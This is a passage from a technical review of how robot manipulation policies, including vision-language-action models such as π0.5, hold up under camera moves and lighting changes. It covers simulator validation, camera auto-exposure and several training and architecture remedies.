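Even a positive correlation would have meant little here, because nothing links the first trial in one scene to the first trial in the other. The average success rates are more informative. They were 24%, 64% and 36% for the arranged combinations and 12%, 46% and 20% for the matching realistic scenes, so the realistic scenes were harder each time, by 12 to 18 percentage points.

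### The size of a drop

To check whether a simulator predicts the size of a drop, we need four success rates, with and without the change in each world. The error is

(s₀ − s₁)ₛᵢₘ − (s₀ − s₁)ᵣₑₐₗ,

where s₀ is the nominal success rate and s₁ the rate after the change. All four rates are uncertain, so the error is hard to pin down. With n separate rollouts per rate and success near 50%, its 95% interval is about ±1.96/√n, which is 62 points for 10 rollouts and 20 points for 100.

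Pumacay and colleagues nearly provide these numbers. The success rates of their simulated and real policies differed by 6.7 points with nothing changed and by less than 5 points under new lamp colours. The drop caused by the new colours can therefore differ between simulation and the real robot by at most about 12 points. That is encouraging, but each rate probably comes from only 120 rollouts (four tasks, each with three runs of ten episodes), so the difference between the two drops is uncertain by about 18 points either way.

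Sedlacek, Yefanov and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest recent check in *REALM*. Their simulated suite has 15 kinds of change, including shifts of the scene camera and changes in light colour and intensity. To validate it, they made a simulated copy of a workspace in their lab that the policies had never seen, then ran nearly 800 pairs of real and simulated rollouts with three VLAs, seven tasks and five visual and behavioural changes.

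They also made the simulated arm move like the real one by replaying three recorded movements and adjusting 14 settings for joint friction and inertia until the simulated joint angles followed the real ones. Without this step, a policy could fail in simulation because the arm responds differently, regardless of the camera or lighting.

In *REALM*, simulated and real results were strongly correlated, both overall and under each change separately. The simulated scores were also close to the real ones, which matters because a simulator that gets the score right before and after a change also gets the drop right. But 800 pairs spread over three policies, seven tasks and at least five conditions leave no more than about eight pairs for each combination. Sedlacek and colleagues also scored partial progress through a task instead of success. So although *REALM* is good evidence for the simulator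 as a whole, it is weak evidence about any one task under one camera or lighting change.

### A room eleven times darker

One recent experiment shows that a real lighting change may not appear in the images a policy receives. Cowling (2026), in *Camera equalisation of an 11.5× drop in environmental illuminance*, trained four policies on the same 50 demonstrations with an SO-101, a low-cost robot arm. The arm had to put a green ball into a basket and ignore two red balls. The setup used a fixed front camera and a wrist camera, both ordinary USB models.

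Each policy made ten attempts in normal light, which averaged 519 lux on the workspace, and ten in low light, which averaged 45 lux. The ball started from the same ten places in both conditions.

| Policy | Normal light | Low light | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 5 of 10 | 4 of 10 | −10 (−45 to +29) |
| SmolVLA | 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 | −10 (−42 to +24) |
| Diffusion Policy | 6 of 10 | 7 of 10 | +10 (−28 to +45) |
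| π0.5 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 0 (−36 to +36) |
| All four | 20 of 40 | 19 of 40 | −2.5 (−23 to +19) |

The results for individual policies are too uncertain to show much, because ten attempts per condition would detect a fall in success rate from 70% to 40% only about one time in eight. The pooled result is more useful. Cowling estimates a 2.4% probability that the average drop is 20 points or more, and a 19% probability that it is 10 points or more.

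This doesn't prove that the policies tolerate dim light, because their camera images darkened very little. The light reaching the front camera fell by 91%, but the average brightness of its images fell by only 3%, from 161 to 156 on a scale of 0 to 255. The wrist images got 19% darker. Both cameras were set to automatic exposure and white balance, which most likely compensated for the lost light. This explanation is an inference, since Cowling didn't repeat the test with the exposure locked, but it is hard to see what else could have kept the front image so bright.

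The lux readings were an even worse guide to colour. The "nominal" condition, normal light, matched the light level in the training recordings, but its front images were warmer and 47% more saturated than the training images. In low light, the colour of the front images closely matched that of the training images.

The two conditions differed in more than brightness. The low-light runs took place a day later, with the lamps off and the daylight screened, so the light came from a different direction. In normal light, the wrist camera also picked up a bright reflection on the floor that was missing from both the training images and the low-light images. The study didn't deliberately test glare or hard shadows.

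Cowling accidentally repeated the low-light attempts with Diffusion Policy ten minutes later, which showed how noisy such a test is. The policy succeeded in 7 of 10 attempts both times, but the outcome was the same at only 6 of the 10 starting places. Two unrelated runs with a 70% success rate would agree at 5.8 places on average, so starting the ball from the same places did little to make these two runs comparable. A test of ten attempts on a real robot could easily appear to contradict a correct simulation.

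### Automatic exposure and white balance

A camera with automatic exposure measures how bright its picture is and adjusts until the average reaches a target. It can collect light for longer in each frame or amplify the signal. In the earlier formula for a pixel, both adjustments raise the exposure g. If L̄ is the average light in the picture and m is the target, the camera aims for

g = m / L̄.

If every light in the room drops to a tenth of its brightness, L̄ drops to a tenth and g rises tenfold. Each pixel depends on g × L, so the image stays the same. If the light doubles, a camera that halves its exposure keeps the edge between the pale box and the table, which disappeared at a fixed exposure.

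With automatic exposure, a bright patch can also darken a target object far from it in the picture, which doesn't happen with fixed exposure. Suppose everything in view has a brightness of 0.4, and the camera adjusts its exposure to keep the average there. If direct sunlight raises a quarter of the picture to 2.0, the average doubles to 0.8. The camera then halves its exposure, and everything outside the bright patch drops to 0.2.

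The correction has limits in dim rooms. A camera running at 30 frames per second can collect light for at most a thirtieth of a second per frame, unless it lowers its frame rate. In that time, a gripper moving at 30 cm per second travels 1 cm. With the example lens, that blurs the gripper across about 3 pixels in the image from a scene camera 1 m away. If the wrist camera moves sideways at the same speed, an object 15 cm away blurs across 18 pixels. Amplifying the signal instead of collecting light for longer avoids this blur but also amplifies noise. Cowling found no sign of extra blur at 45 lux and couldn't measure the noise, because video compression had removed most of it.

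White balance corrects colour much as automatic exposure corrects brightness. The camera multiplies red, green and blue by separate amounts so that surfaces it identifies as white or grey come out neutral. Under a slightly warm lamp, it raises blue and lowers red, which removes most of the tint. Under the 2,500 K lamp in the earlier table, the blue multiplier would have to be about 14 times the red one, which may exceed the camera's range and would make the blue channel noisy. The correction also depends on an estimate of the light's colour, which can be wrong. If the camera uses the assumption that the whole picture should average out to grey, a red tablecloth can trigger the same correction as red light, which shifts the colour of every object on the table.

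Neither correction can remove shadows or highlights, so moving a lamp, adding lamps or replacing direct light with diffuse light still changes the picture from an automatic camera.

### Colour drift in real cameras

Locking a camera's settings doesn't guarantee stable images. In *SimWeaver*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this on three Intel RealSense D435i depth cameras. They fixed the exposure, gain and white balance, recorded 750 frames from two robot poses and compared the colours of white areas.

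The cameras had different white balances, and the gap between red and green values varied by about 39 units (on a scale of 0 to 255) from one camera to another. One camera's average red value also drifted over a range of 29 units within five seconds. Changes in the scene or the viewing angle triggered this drift, and Hu and colleagues found that calibrating the camera beforehand couldn't remove it. For comparison, cutting the room light 11.5-fold changed the average brightness of Cowling's front images by about 5 units.

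Such differences might matter a great deal to a policy trained only in simulation. Hu and colleagues trained π0.5 on simulated demonstrations of five tasks with cloth and plastic bags. The policy succeeded in 91% of 115 real attempts when the training images were randomly changed, mostly in colour and brightness, but failed every time without these changes. The changes also included small shifts and rotations of the image, so colour and brightness may not explain the whole difference.

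### What a simulated lamp change has to include

A simulated lamp change must include the camera's response to represent a real one. The renderer first computes the light from the altered lamps, including shadows and highlights. The simulated camera must then set its exposure from the average brightness, within realistic limits and with a short delay, and adjust its white balance before clipping pixel values. Finally, the simulation adds a small colour error that differs between cameras and can drift during a rollout.

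If a robot's camera settings are locked, the simulation should also keep exposure and white balance fixed, and large drops in simulated light will realistically produce dark images. A team that doesn't know how the robot's cameras will be set needs to test both fixed and automatic settings. Of the lighting tests, dimming with a fixed exposure is probably the least likely to predict failures on a robot whose cameras adjust automatically. Tests that change light direction or shadow strength should be better predictors, although real-world tests have rarely isolated these changes so far.

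*Distilling Touch into Vision-Only Policies for Contact-Rich Manipulation* avoids the mismatch in a different way. Yang and colleagues dimmed the real camera's images in software after capture, so automatic exposure couldn't undo the change. They ran 20 real attempts per task with each method under this dimming. But a camera with automatic exposure may never produce images that dark in a dim room. They tested moved cameras only in simulation.

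Real lamps can be nearly as repeatable as simulated ones. *Physically-based Lighting Generation for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) used a programmable LED panel to create six lighting conditions and ran 20 real attempts for each combination of task, condition and training method. With 20 attempts with a change and 20 without, the real drop in success rate is uncertain by about 31 percentage points, and adding simulated rollouts does not reduce that uncertainty. Narrowing it to 10 points takes about 190 real attempts in each condition, or a little over six hours of robot time for one policy and one change if each attempt takes a minute. A team that saves the camera images from those attempts can also check whether the simulated lamps produced similar images.

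## Which training and design changes reduce these failures?

Training on many camera poses prevents most of the failures that a moved scene camera causes. Changes to the inputs, the training objective or the network can prevent some of the rest, although several require depth images or the camera's exact pose. Most of the recent remedies address camera changes, and there is much less evidence about what helps with lighting changes.

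### More varied training images

The easiest remedy is to alter images that a team already has. Random cropping cuts a slightly smaller picture from a random place in each training image, which shifts everything in view by the same number of pixels. Turning the camera slightly has nearly the same effect; with the example camera, a turn of about 2° matches a 10-pixel shift. Cropping produces no parallax, so it is a poor imitation of a camera that slides sideways.

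Xie and colleagues found that random crops helped their real robot most with new camera angles and new table textures. The help with camera angles makes sense because they changed the angle by turning the robot's head, which shifts the image roughly as a crop does. They also tried photometric distortion, which randomly changes an image's brightness, contrast, saturation and hue, blanks out patches and adds noise. It helped mainly with new textures. The policy trained with both methods still succeeded in only 45.8% of attempts with new head angles.

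Adding training environments helped more. In Factor World, raising their number from 5 to 100 closed most of the generalization gap. The total number of demonstrations stayed the same, so the improvement came from variety. For the task of moving a block to a goal, the 2,000 demonstrations were either 400 from each of 5 environments or 20 from each of 100. Success in the training environments fell slightly as variety increased, and Xie and colleagues suggest that larger networks might fit the varied data better.

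The extra variety can come from other tasks. Only 35.2% of the demonstrations for the real robot came from the setting used in the tests, and the rest showed tasks such as opening a fridge. A policy trained without the rest did about as well on the original tasks but worse when the scene changed. Image encoders pretrained on data without robots were less useful. In Factor World, they did well in the training environments but much worse in new ones.

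Fei and colleagues applied the same idea to a VLA, OpenVLA-OFT. They used the *LIBERO-Plus* software to produce more than 20,000 successful trajectories in altered scenes, then fine-tuned the model on them. The table compares this fine-tuned model with OpenVLA-OFT trained on all four ordinary LIBERO suites.

| Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Scene camera | 55.6% | 92.8% |
| Image noise | 78.6% | 89.3% |
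| Object layout | 68.7% | 77.6% |
| Robot's starting pose | 21.7% | 30.3% |
| Wording of the instruction | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Background | 91.0% | 93.9% |
| Lighting | 92.7% | 94.9% |

Retraining removed 84% of the camera failures and 30% of the lighting failures. The lighting gain is uncertain by about 2 points either way, so it may be close to zero. This policy had few lighting failures before retraining, and the experiment doesn't show what retraining would do for a policy such as OpenVLA, which lost nearly all its successes under new lamps.

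### When one generator makes both the training and the test scenes

The same software produced both the training scenes and the test scenes behind the 92.8% score, so the policy may have learned to handle the particular camera movements that the software makes rather than camera movement in general. This doesn't matter for a robot whose camera will only ever move in those ways, but the score is little evidence of how the policy will handle a change that nobody programmed.

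A stricter test would withhold part of the variation from training. Withholding a range, such as all camera orbits beyond 45°, shows whether the policy can extrapolate. A still harder test withholds a whole kind of change. For example, a team could train on moved cameras and new backgrounds, then test under new lighting. If the lighting score rose too, the policy would have learned to rely less on the exact look of the scene; if not, it would have learned only the changes it was trained on.

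Changing the robot's starting pose may come close to such a test. Fei and colleagues trained on successful replays of recorded commands. A replayed movement that starts from the wrong place will usually miss, so the training data probably contains few examples of large changes in starting pose. The score under starting-pose changes rose by less than 9 points, to 30%.

Policies also do worse as the gaps between training views grow. In *From Fixed to Free Cameras*, Li and colleagues trained π0 on views spaced around the robot and tested it on views in between. Its success rate was 33.2% with training views every 15°, 25.5% with views every 30° and 16.8% with views every 45°. The team recorded 100 demonstrations per view, so wider spacing also meant fewer demonstrations, which may explain part of the decline.

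### Depth images and camera pose as inputs

A different approach is to give the policy positions in space in place of positions in the picture. If a depth image gives a distance Z for the pixel u to the right of the image centre and v below it, the surface point lies at

(uZ/f, vZ/f, Z)

relative to the camera. Rotating this point by the camera's orientation R and adding the camera's position t gives its place relative to the robot. A can then has the same coordinates from every viewpoint.

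The 3D policies in *THE COLOSSEUM*, PerAct and RVT, work this way, so moving the cameras barely affected them. They also use colour, so recolouring the handled object still hurt their performance. The method needs correct values for R and t. If someone knocks the camera 5 cm sideways and nobody recalibrates it, every point is off by 5 cm, and the arm misses by as much as it would under a policy with a memorised link.

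Nakura, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on What Matters for Viewpoint-Generalizable Policies*, tested DP3, the policy that receives only a point cloud, on opening a cabinet. It opened the door 50.9% as far as an expert program did when the cameras were fixed in training and testing, and 43.9% as far when they were random in both. In MetaFine, DP3 lost most of its successes under the most severe camera change. The drop was probably smaller in Nakura and colleagues' test because they supplied the true pose of each random camera and also trained on random cameras.

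A policy can also receive the camera's pose without any depth. Jiang and colleagues studied a method that gives each pixel six numbers, called Plücker coordinates, that describe its line of sight. Three give the line's direction d, and the other three are the cross product c × d, where c is the camera's position. The network still has to estimate how far along the line the object is.

Nakura and colleagues compared several ways to supply camera information, using the same image encoder and nearly the same network. The cameras were randomized in both training and testing. The cabinet column shows how far the door was opened relative to the expert's result, and the other two tasks are scored by success rate.

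| What the policy receives | Cabinet | Can | Square assembly | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images only | 39.5% | 68.7% | 24.0% | 44.1% |
| Images and Plücker coordinates | 39.5% | 68.0% | 22.7% | 43.4% |
| Images redrawn from fixed viewpoints | 52.8% | 62.0% | 32.0% | 48.9% |
| Images with a 3D position for each patch | 64.4% | 96.7% | 29.3% | 63.5% |

Giving the policy the camera's position made no difference here. The last two methods did better on average, but they also use depth, which the first two do not. The 19-point gain in the bottom row therefore reflects the effect of depth as well as the method.

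The best method changes how the network compares parts of the scene. The network is a transformer, which splits each image into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token. Nakura and colleagues rotate pairs of numbers in each token by an angle proportional to the patch's position x relative to the robot. Position then affects the comparison of tokens at x₁ and x₂ only through x₁ − x₂. The gripper also has a token, so comparing it with the can's token reflects how far the can is from the gripper, not where either appears in the image.

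The full policy, VGP, still performed best from steeper and more oblique views than any in training. It opened the cabinet 51.4% as far as the expert did, compared with 45.6% for the policy using redrawn images and 29.8% for the one using Plücker coordinates. It also tolerated calibration errors of about 1 cm and 1°, which the team expects on a real robot, but it tended to perform worse as the depth images became noisier.

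### Requiring the same action from two views

Huang and colleagues keep the policy's ordinary inputs but train it on pairs of images that show the same physical state from two camera poses, penalising it when its two outputs differ. The method, published in August 2026, applies to policies such as π0.5 that generate movements by flow matching. These policies start with random numbers ε and gradually turn them into a movement. At each step, the network outputs a velocity v, which determines the direction in which the numbers change. For a demonstrated movement a, the correct velocity is u = ε − a, because this version of flow matching runs time backwards from noise to movement.

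If v₀ is the output for the nominal view and v₁ the output for the moved camera, the training loss is

½(‖v₀ − u‖² + ‖v₁ − u‖²) + w‖v₁ − v₀‖².

The first part of the loss trains both views on the demonstrated movement, and the second penalises disagreement between their outputs, with weight w. Two correct outputs already agree, so the second part matters only when the network makes errors. The first part equals the squared error of the average output plus a penalty on half the difference between the outputs. At the chosen setting, the second part makes that penalty about 2.8 times as large, so the loss penalises errors that depend on the camera more heavily than errors common to both views.

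All the policies below started from π0.5 and used no wrist image.

| Training | Camera unmoved | Camera moved |
|---|---|---|
| One camera pose | 91.1% | 16.8% |
| Public *LIBERO-Plus* camera data | 78.7% | 74.7% |
| Matched pairs, no penalty for disagreement | 93.6% | 79.8% |
| Matched pairs with the penalty | 94.2% | 87.2% |
| Penalty applied to mismatched pairs | 50.8% | 25.8% |

Matched image pairs alone added 63 points, and the penalty added another 7.4. The smaller gain is still reliable, because the worst of three training runs with the penalty beat the best of three without it by 6 points. In the last row, the penalty compared outputs from different physical states, which pushed the policy towards making the same movement regardless of state.

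Huang and colleagues also restricted the training pairs to part of each camera range and tested beyond it, which the *LIBERO-Plus* retraining did not do. In both training runs, the penalty helped with larger sideways orbits, distances and rotations than any in the pairs. The pairs also included cameras raised by 8°, but at 15° the policy with the penalty did worse than the one without it. Restricting the pairs also lowered success with the camera unmoved, which didn't happen when the pairs covered the whole range.

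On a real robot, the team recorded demonstrations with three synchronized cameras and tested the policies from three new positions. At the new positions, the penalty raised successes from 48 to 67 of 90 attempts. It made almost no difference at the training positions, where the policies succeeded 80 and 79 times. The largest gains on the real robot came at the highest new position, the opposite of the simulated result. This could be chance, since there were only ten attempts per task and position, or the real training cameras may have differed more in height than the simulated ones.

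### Predicting where the gripper and object are

After finding that small policies rely heavily on proprioception, Tu and colleagues developed ViewPACT, which removes proprioceptive readings from the input. During training, the network instead learns to predict the positions and orientations of the gripper and the target object from the image. The labels for these predictions are relative to the camera, so they change with the view. On the robot, the policy receives only camera images and outputs only movements.

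The labels come mostly from simulation. A motion planner moves a simulated arm to complete each task with objects of the right type, and the simulator renders frames from many camera positions. The simulated scenes don't have to match the real ones, because the policy learns its movements from real demonstrations. Existing vision models provide a second set of labels by estimating the object's pose in each frame of those demonstrations.

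In simulation, predicting the poses of both the object and the gripper raised average success from unseen viewpoints from 37.4% to 78.4%. Predicting only the object's pose gave 55.2%, and predicting only the gripper's gave 45.2%. On opening a laptop, the gripper-only version succeeded 12% of the time, compared with 36% for the untreated policy. Predicting one pose may be less effective because a reach depends on the displacement between gripper and object, which neither pose supplies alone. When the same amount of training data used random arm and object positions, the method was unreliable and sometimes lowered success.

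The real-robot tests compare ViewPACT with other uses of simulated or generated data. Each method had 160 attempts across four tasks and four new camera positions.

| Training | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Real demonstrations from one view | 5 of 160 | 3.1% |
| Plus simulated movements | 28 of 160 | 17.5% |
| Plus poses from real images | 45 of 160 | 28.1% |
| Plus poses from simulated images | 46 of 160 | 28.8% |
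| Plus generated images from new viewpoints | 49 of 160 | 30.6% |
| Plus both kinds of pose (ViewPACT) | 109 of 160 | 68.1% |

Pose labels from real images and from simulation worked far better together than either did alone. The real-image labels helped more when the camera had moved a little, and the simulation labels helped more when it had moved further. Even with both, success fell from 78.8% for the two smaller camera moves to 57.5% for the two larger ones.

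ViewPACT's gains were smaller for other kinds of change. Average success in simulation rose from 24% to 34% with new objects, from 14% to 25% with new scenes and from 40% to 53% with a different lens. Each figure comes from 100 rollouts, so these gains are only slightly larger than their uncertainty. The simulated training images also varied in objects, backgrounds and lighting, so training on varied images did not by itself make the policy robust to every kind of variation they contained.

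### Networks built for cameras that move

The design of the network affects how much a policy can learn from varied views. Many policies compress each image into a single short list of numbers before choosing a movement. When Nakura and colleagues did this in their own policy by keeping only the largest value of each feature, its score on the cabinet task fell by 9 points with fixed cameras and by 29 with random ones. The choice of image encoder mattered much less, with an old, small encoder averaging 57.2% across the three tasks and the best one 63.5%.

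*VersaCamVLA* (Han, Shi et al., 2026) adds a separate module that summarises the scene. The module takes images from any number of cameras, along with each camera's pose and lens data, and produces a fixed-size summary. To train it, the team had a second network predict what other cameras would see from the summary. The wrist camera automatically supplied many of the viewpoints because it moves with the arm. The team then froze the module and fed a compressed version of its summary to π0.5 along with the usual images.

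In simulation, with four cameras at unseen poses, VersaCamVLA's success rate fell from 53.44% to 52.63%, while ordinary π0.5's fell from 48.88% to 32.88%. These figures are consistent with 1,600 rollouts each, so VersaCamVLA's true loss could be as much as 4 points, still far less than π0.5's 16-point drop. On a real robot, unseen poses cut π0.5's success rate from 41.7% to 13.3%, while VersaCamVLA succeeded 53.3% of the time from the usual poses and 58.3% from new ones. Part of VersaCamVLA's advantage comes from receiving the new camera poses, which π0.5 does not.

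CamVLA, the policy that Li and colleagues propose, estimates the camera's pose from the image. One part of the network outputs a movement relative to the camera, such as 2 cm to the left in the picture. Another estimates the rotation R between the camera and the robot's base. The movement that the arm carries out is

Δp_robot = R × Δp_camera.

Because the movement is relative, the camera's position does not matter, and only errors in the estimated rotation do. When Li and colleagues turned a real camera 15° around the robot, the rotation estimate was off by 9.4° on average. An error of that size sends a 10 cm movement about 1.6 cm off course, which the policy has a chance to correct using later images.

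In simulation, CamVLA raised π0's success from unseen views from 33.2% to 51.4%, and that of GR00T N1.7 from 28.4% to 38.4%. But it also raised π0's success from the training views, from 36.5% to 54.4%. The gap between training views and unseen ones stayed at about 3 points, so CamVLA mainly helped π0 learn from demonstrations recorded from many angles. The real robot shows a similar pattern:

| Camera turned by | π0 | π0 with CamVLA | GR00T | GR00T with CamVLA |
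|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 63.3% | 79.0% | 64.7% | 80.7% |
| 5° | 53.3% | 68.0% | 52.0% | 72.3% |
| 10° | 39.3% | 55.3% | 35.7% | 53.0% |
| 15° | 16.0% | 29.3% | 14.7% | 33.0% |

CamVLA helped π0 about as much with the camera in its original position as after a 15° turn. It increased the share of successes retained after the turn from 25% to 37% for π0 and from 23% to 41% for GR00T, but most rollouts at 15° still failed. Supplying the true camera rotation in simulation raised the average success rate only from 51.4% to 52.3%, so the remaining failures come mostly from the unfamiliar look of the scene.

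*WARP-VLA* deals with a moved wrist camera, which neither CamVLA nor Huang and colleagues' method does. It inserts an adapter between π0.5's image encoder and the rest of the policy, and leaves both unchanged. The adapter trains on pairs of simulated wrist images, one from the usual mount and one from a shifted mount, and learns to convert the shifted image's features into those of the usual image. It contains 15 specialised parts for different shifts and tilts, and estimates from the image how to blend them.

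| Wrist camera moved by | π0.5 | With camera pose as input | With AnyCamVLA | With WARP-VLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 cm | 95.2% | 92.3% | 97.1% | 98.2% |
| 2 cm | 90.5% | 86.8% | 93.6% | 95.5% |
| 4 cm | 20.9% | 60.0% | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| 6 cm | 6.1% | 40.2% | 49.5% | 58.8% |

AnyCamVLA redraws each image as the original camera would have seen it, which requires both camera poses. Using camera pose as an input helped here, unlike in Nakura and colleagues' comparison, although some of the gain may come from the views used to train that version. Most of WARP-VLA's benefit comes from having any adapter. Over the three distances, π0.5 alone averaged 39.2%, a single shared adapter without the specialised parts averaged 74.8%, and the full design averaged 78.3%.

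The test mounts all lie within the range of shifts used in training, so these scores are open to the same objection as the *LIBERO-Plus* retraining. The real robot was a harder test, because the adapter had trained only on simulated images. Over nine altered mounts, success rose from 36.7% to 48.7%, a gain of 12 points, give or take about 6. An adapter also can't restore parts of the scene that are out of the camera's view. After large shifts, the robot sometimes opened its gripper too early, possibly because too little of the gripper was in view.

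### What the remedies cost

The table compares each method's requirements and its effect when the camera is in its usual place. A dash means there is no matching comparison.

| Remedy | Extra needs in training | Extra needs on the robot | Success with the usual camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| *LIBERO-Plus* camera data, as tested by Huang and colleagues | varied trajectories | none | 91.1% → 78.7% |
| Same action from two views | matched images of each state | none | 91.1% → 94.2% |
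| ViewPACT | 100,000 labelled simulated images per task | none | – |
| VGP | depth and camera poses | depth and camera poses | – |
| VersaCamVLA | camera poses and object outlines | camera poses | 48.9% → 53.4% |
| CamVLA with π0, real robot | demonstrations from several calibrated cameras | none | 63.3% → 79.0% |
| WARP-VLA with π0.5 | ten new wrist views of each demonstration | none | 95.2% → 98.2% |

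Training on varied views does not necessarily lower nominal success. Training on the public *LIBERO-Plus* data lowered π0.5's nominal success by 12 points, but training on the matched pairs did not lower it, perhaps because each pair includes the nominal view.

Calibration is the most awkward requirement, because the methods that need it can fail when someone bumps a camera, which is an accident they are meant to handle. A team that moves a camera on purpose can measure its new pose, but if nobody notices a bump, the recorded pose will be wrong. Only the methods that add nothing to the robot avoid relying on that recorded pose.

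Those methods move the extra work to training. Matched pairs are easy to render in a simulator, but on a real robot they require synchronized cameras, which rules out most existing datasets with a single scene camera. The result with mismatched pairs suggests that separate recordings of the same task can't replace them. WARP-VLA's adapter took about 30 hours to train on eight graphics cards, and each policy with a different image encoder needs its own adapter. CamVLA adds only about a millisecond to each 61-millisecond decision, but its real-robot version was trained on 100 demonstrations per task from each of five camera positions.

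### Remedies for glare, shadows and colour

A method that handles moved cameras well may help little when the scene's appearance changes. With three cameras in unaltered simulated scenes, VersaCamVLA succeeded in 52.6% of rollouts and π0.5 in 35.9%. When the simulator randomised the scenes' appearance, their success rates were nearly equal, at 23.0% and 21.6%.

One part of VersaCamVLA's training did help in those scenes. Han and colleagues worried that a module trained only to predict colours would concentrate on texture, lighting and background, so they also trained it to predict the outlines of objects and which object each pixel belongs to. In a separate comparison on the randomised scenes, this raised success from 20.9% to 29.5%. A mug's outline doesn't move when the lamps change colour, which may explain part of the gain, but the test doesn't separate lighting from other changes in appearance.

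Photometric distortion is the simplest remedy for changes in colour and brightness. Hu and colleagues' simulation-trained policy for cloth and bags did not work on a real robot without random image changes, mostly of this kind. Photometric distortion can imitate a dimmer or slightly tinted lamp but, like any change to a finished image, it can't move shadows or highlights.

Rendering the training scenes under varied lighting can reduce lighting failures. To train a policy that opens real microwaves, Nakura and colleagues rendered simulated ones under 485 photographed lighting environments, with a 30-fold range of intensity and random surface roughness and shininess. This should produce many kinds of glare and shadow. The policy worked on the real robot, but the team didn't train a version without the lighting changes, so it is unknown how much those changes helped. *Physically-based Lighting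 Generation for Robotic Manipulation*, the study that used an LED panel, addresses lighting directly. Majumdar and colleagues improved their policies' performance under blue light by using demonstrations recorded under it.

Removing colour from the input, as DP3 does, is more drastic. It protected DP3 from new lamps in MetaFine, but a policy without colour can't sort red blocks from blue ones. Its depth images must also stay accurate under the new lighting, which is certain only in a simulator. Nakura and colleagues computed depth on their real robot from pairs of ordinary camera images, which glare could still degrade.

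Huang and colleagues' penalty could be adapted to lighting changes with almost no modification, though they list lighting among the conditions they have not tested. A simulator would render each state from the same camera under the training lamps and under new ones, and training would penalise any difference between the policy's outputs for the two images. Training would have to exclude images in which glare hides the target, because the penalty would otherwise push the policy to act confidently on an object that isn't visible.
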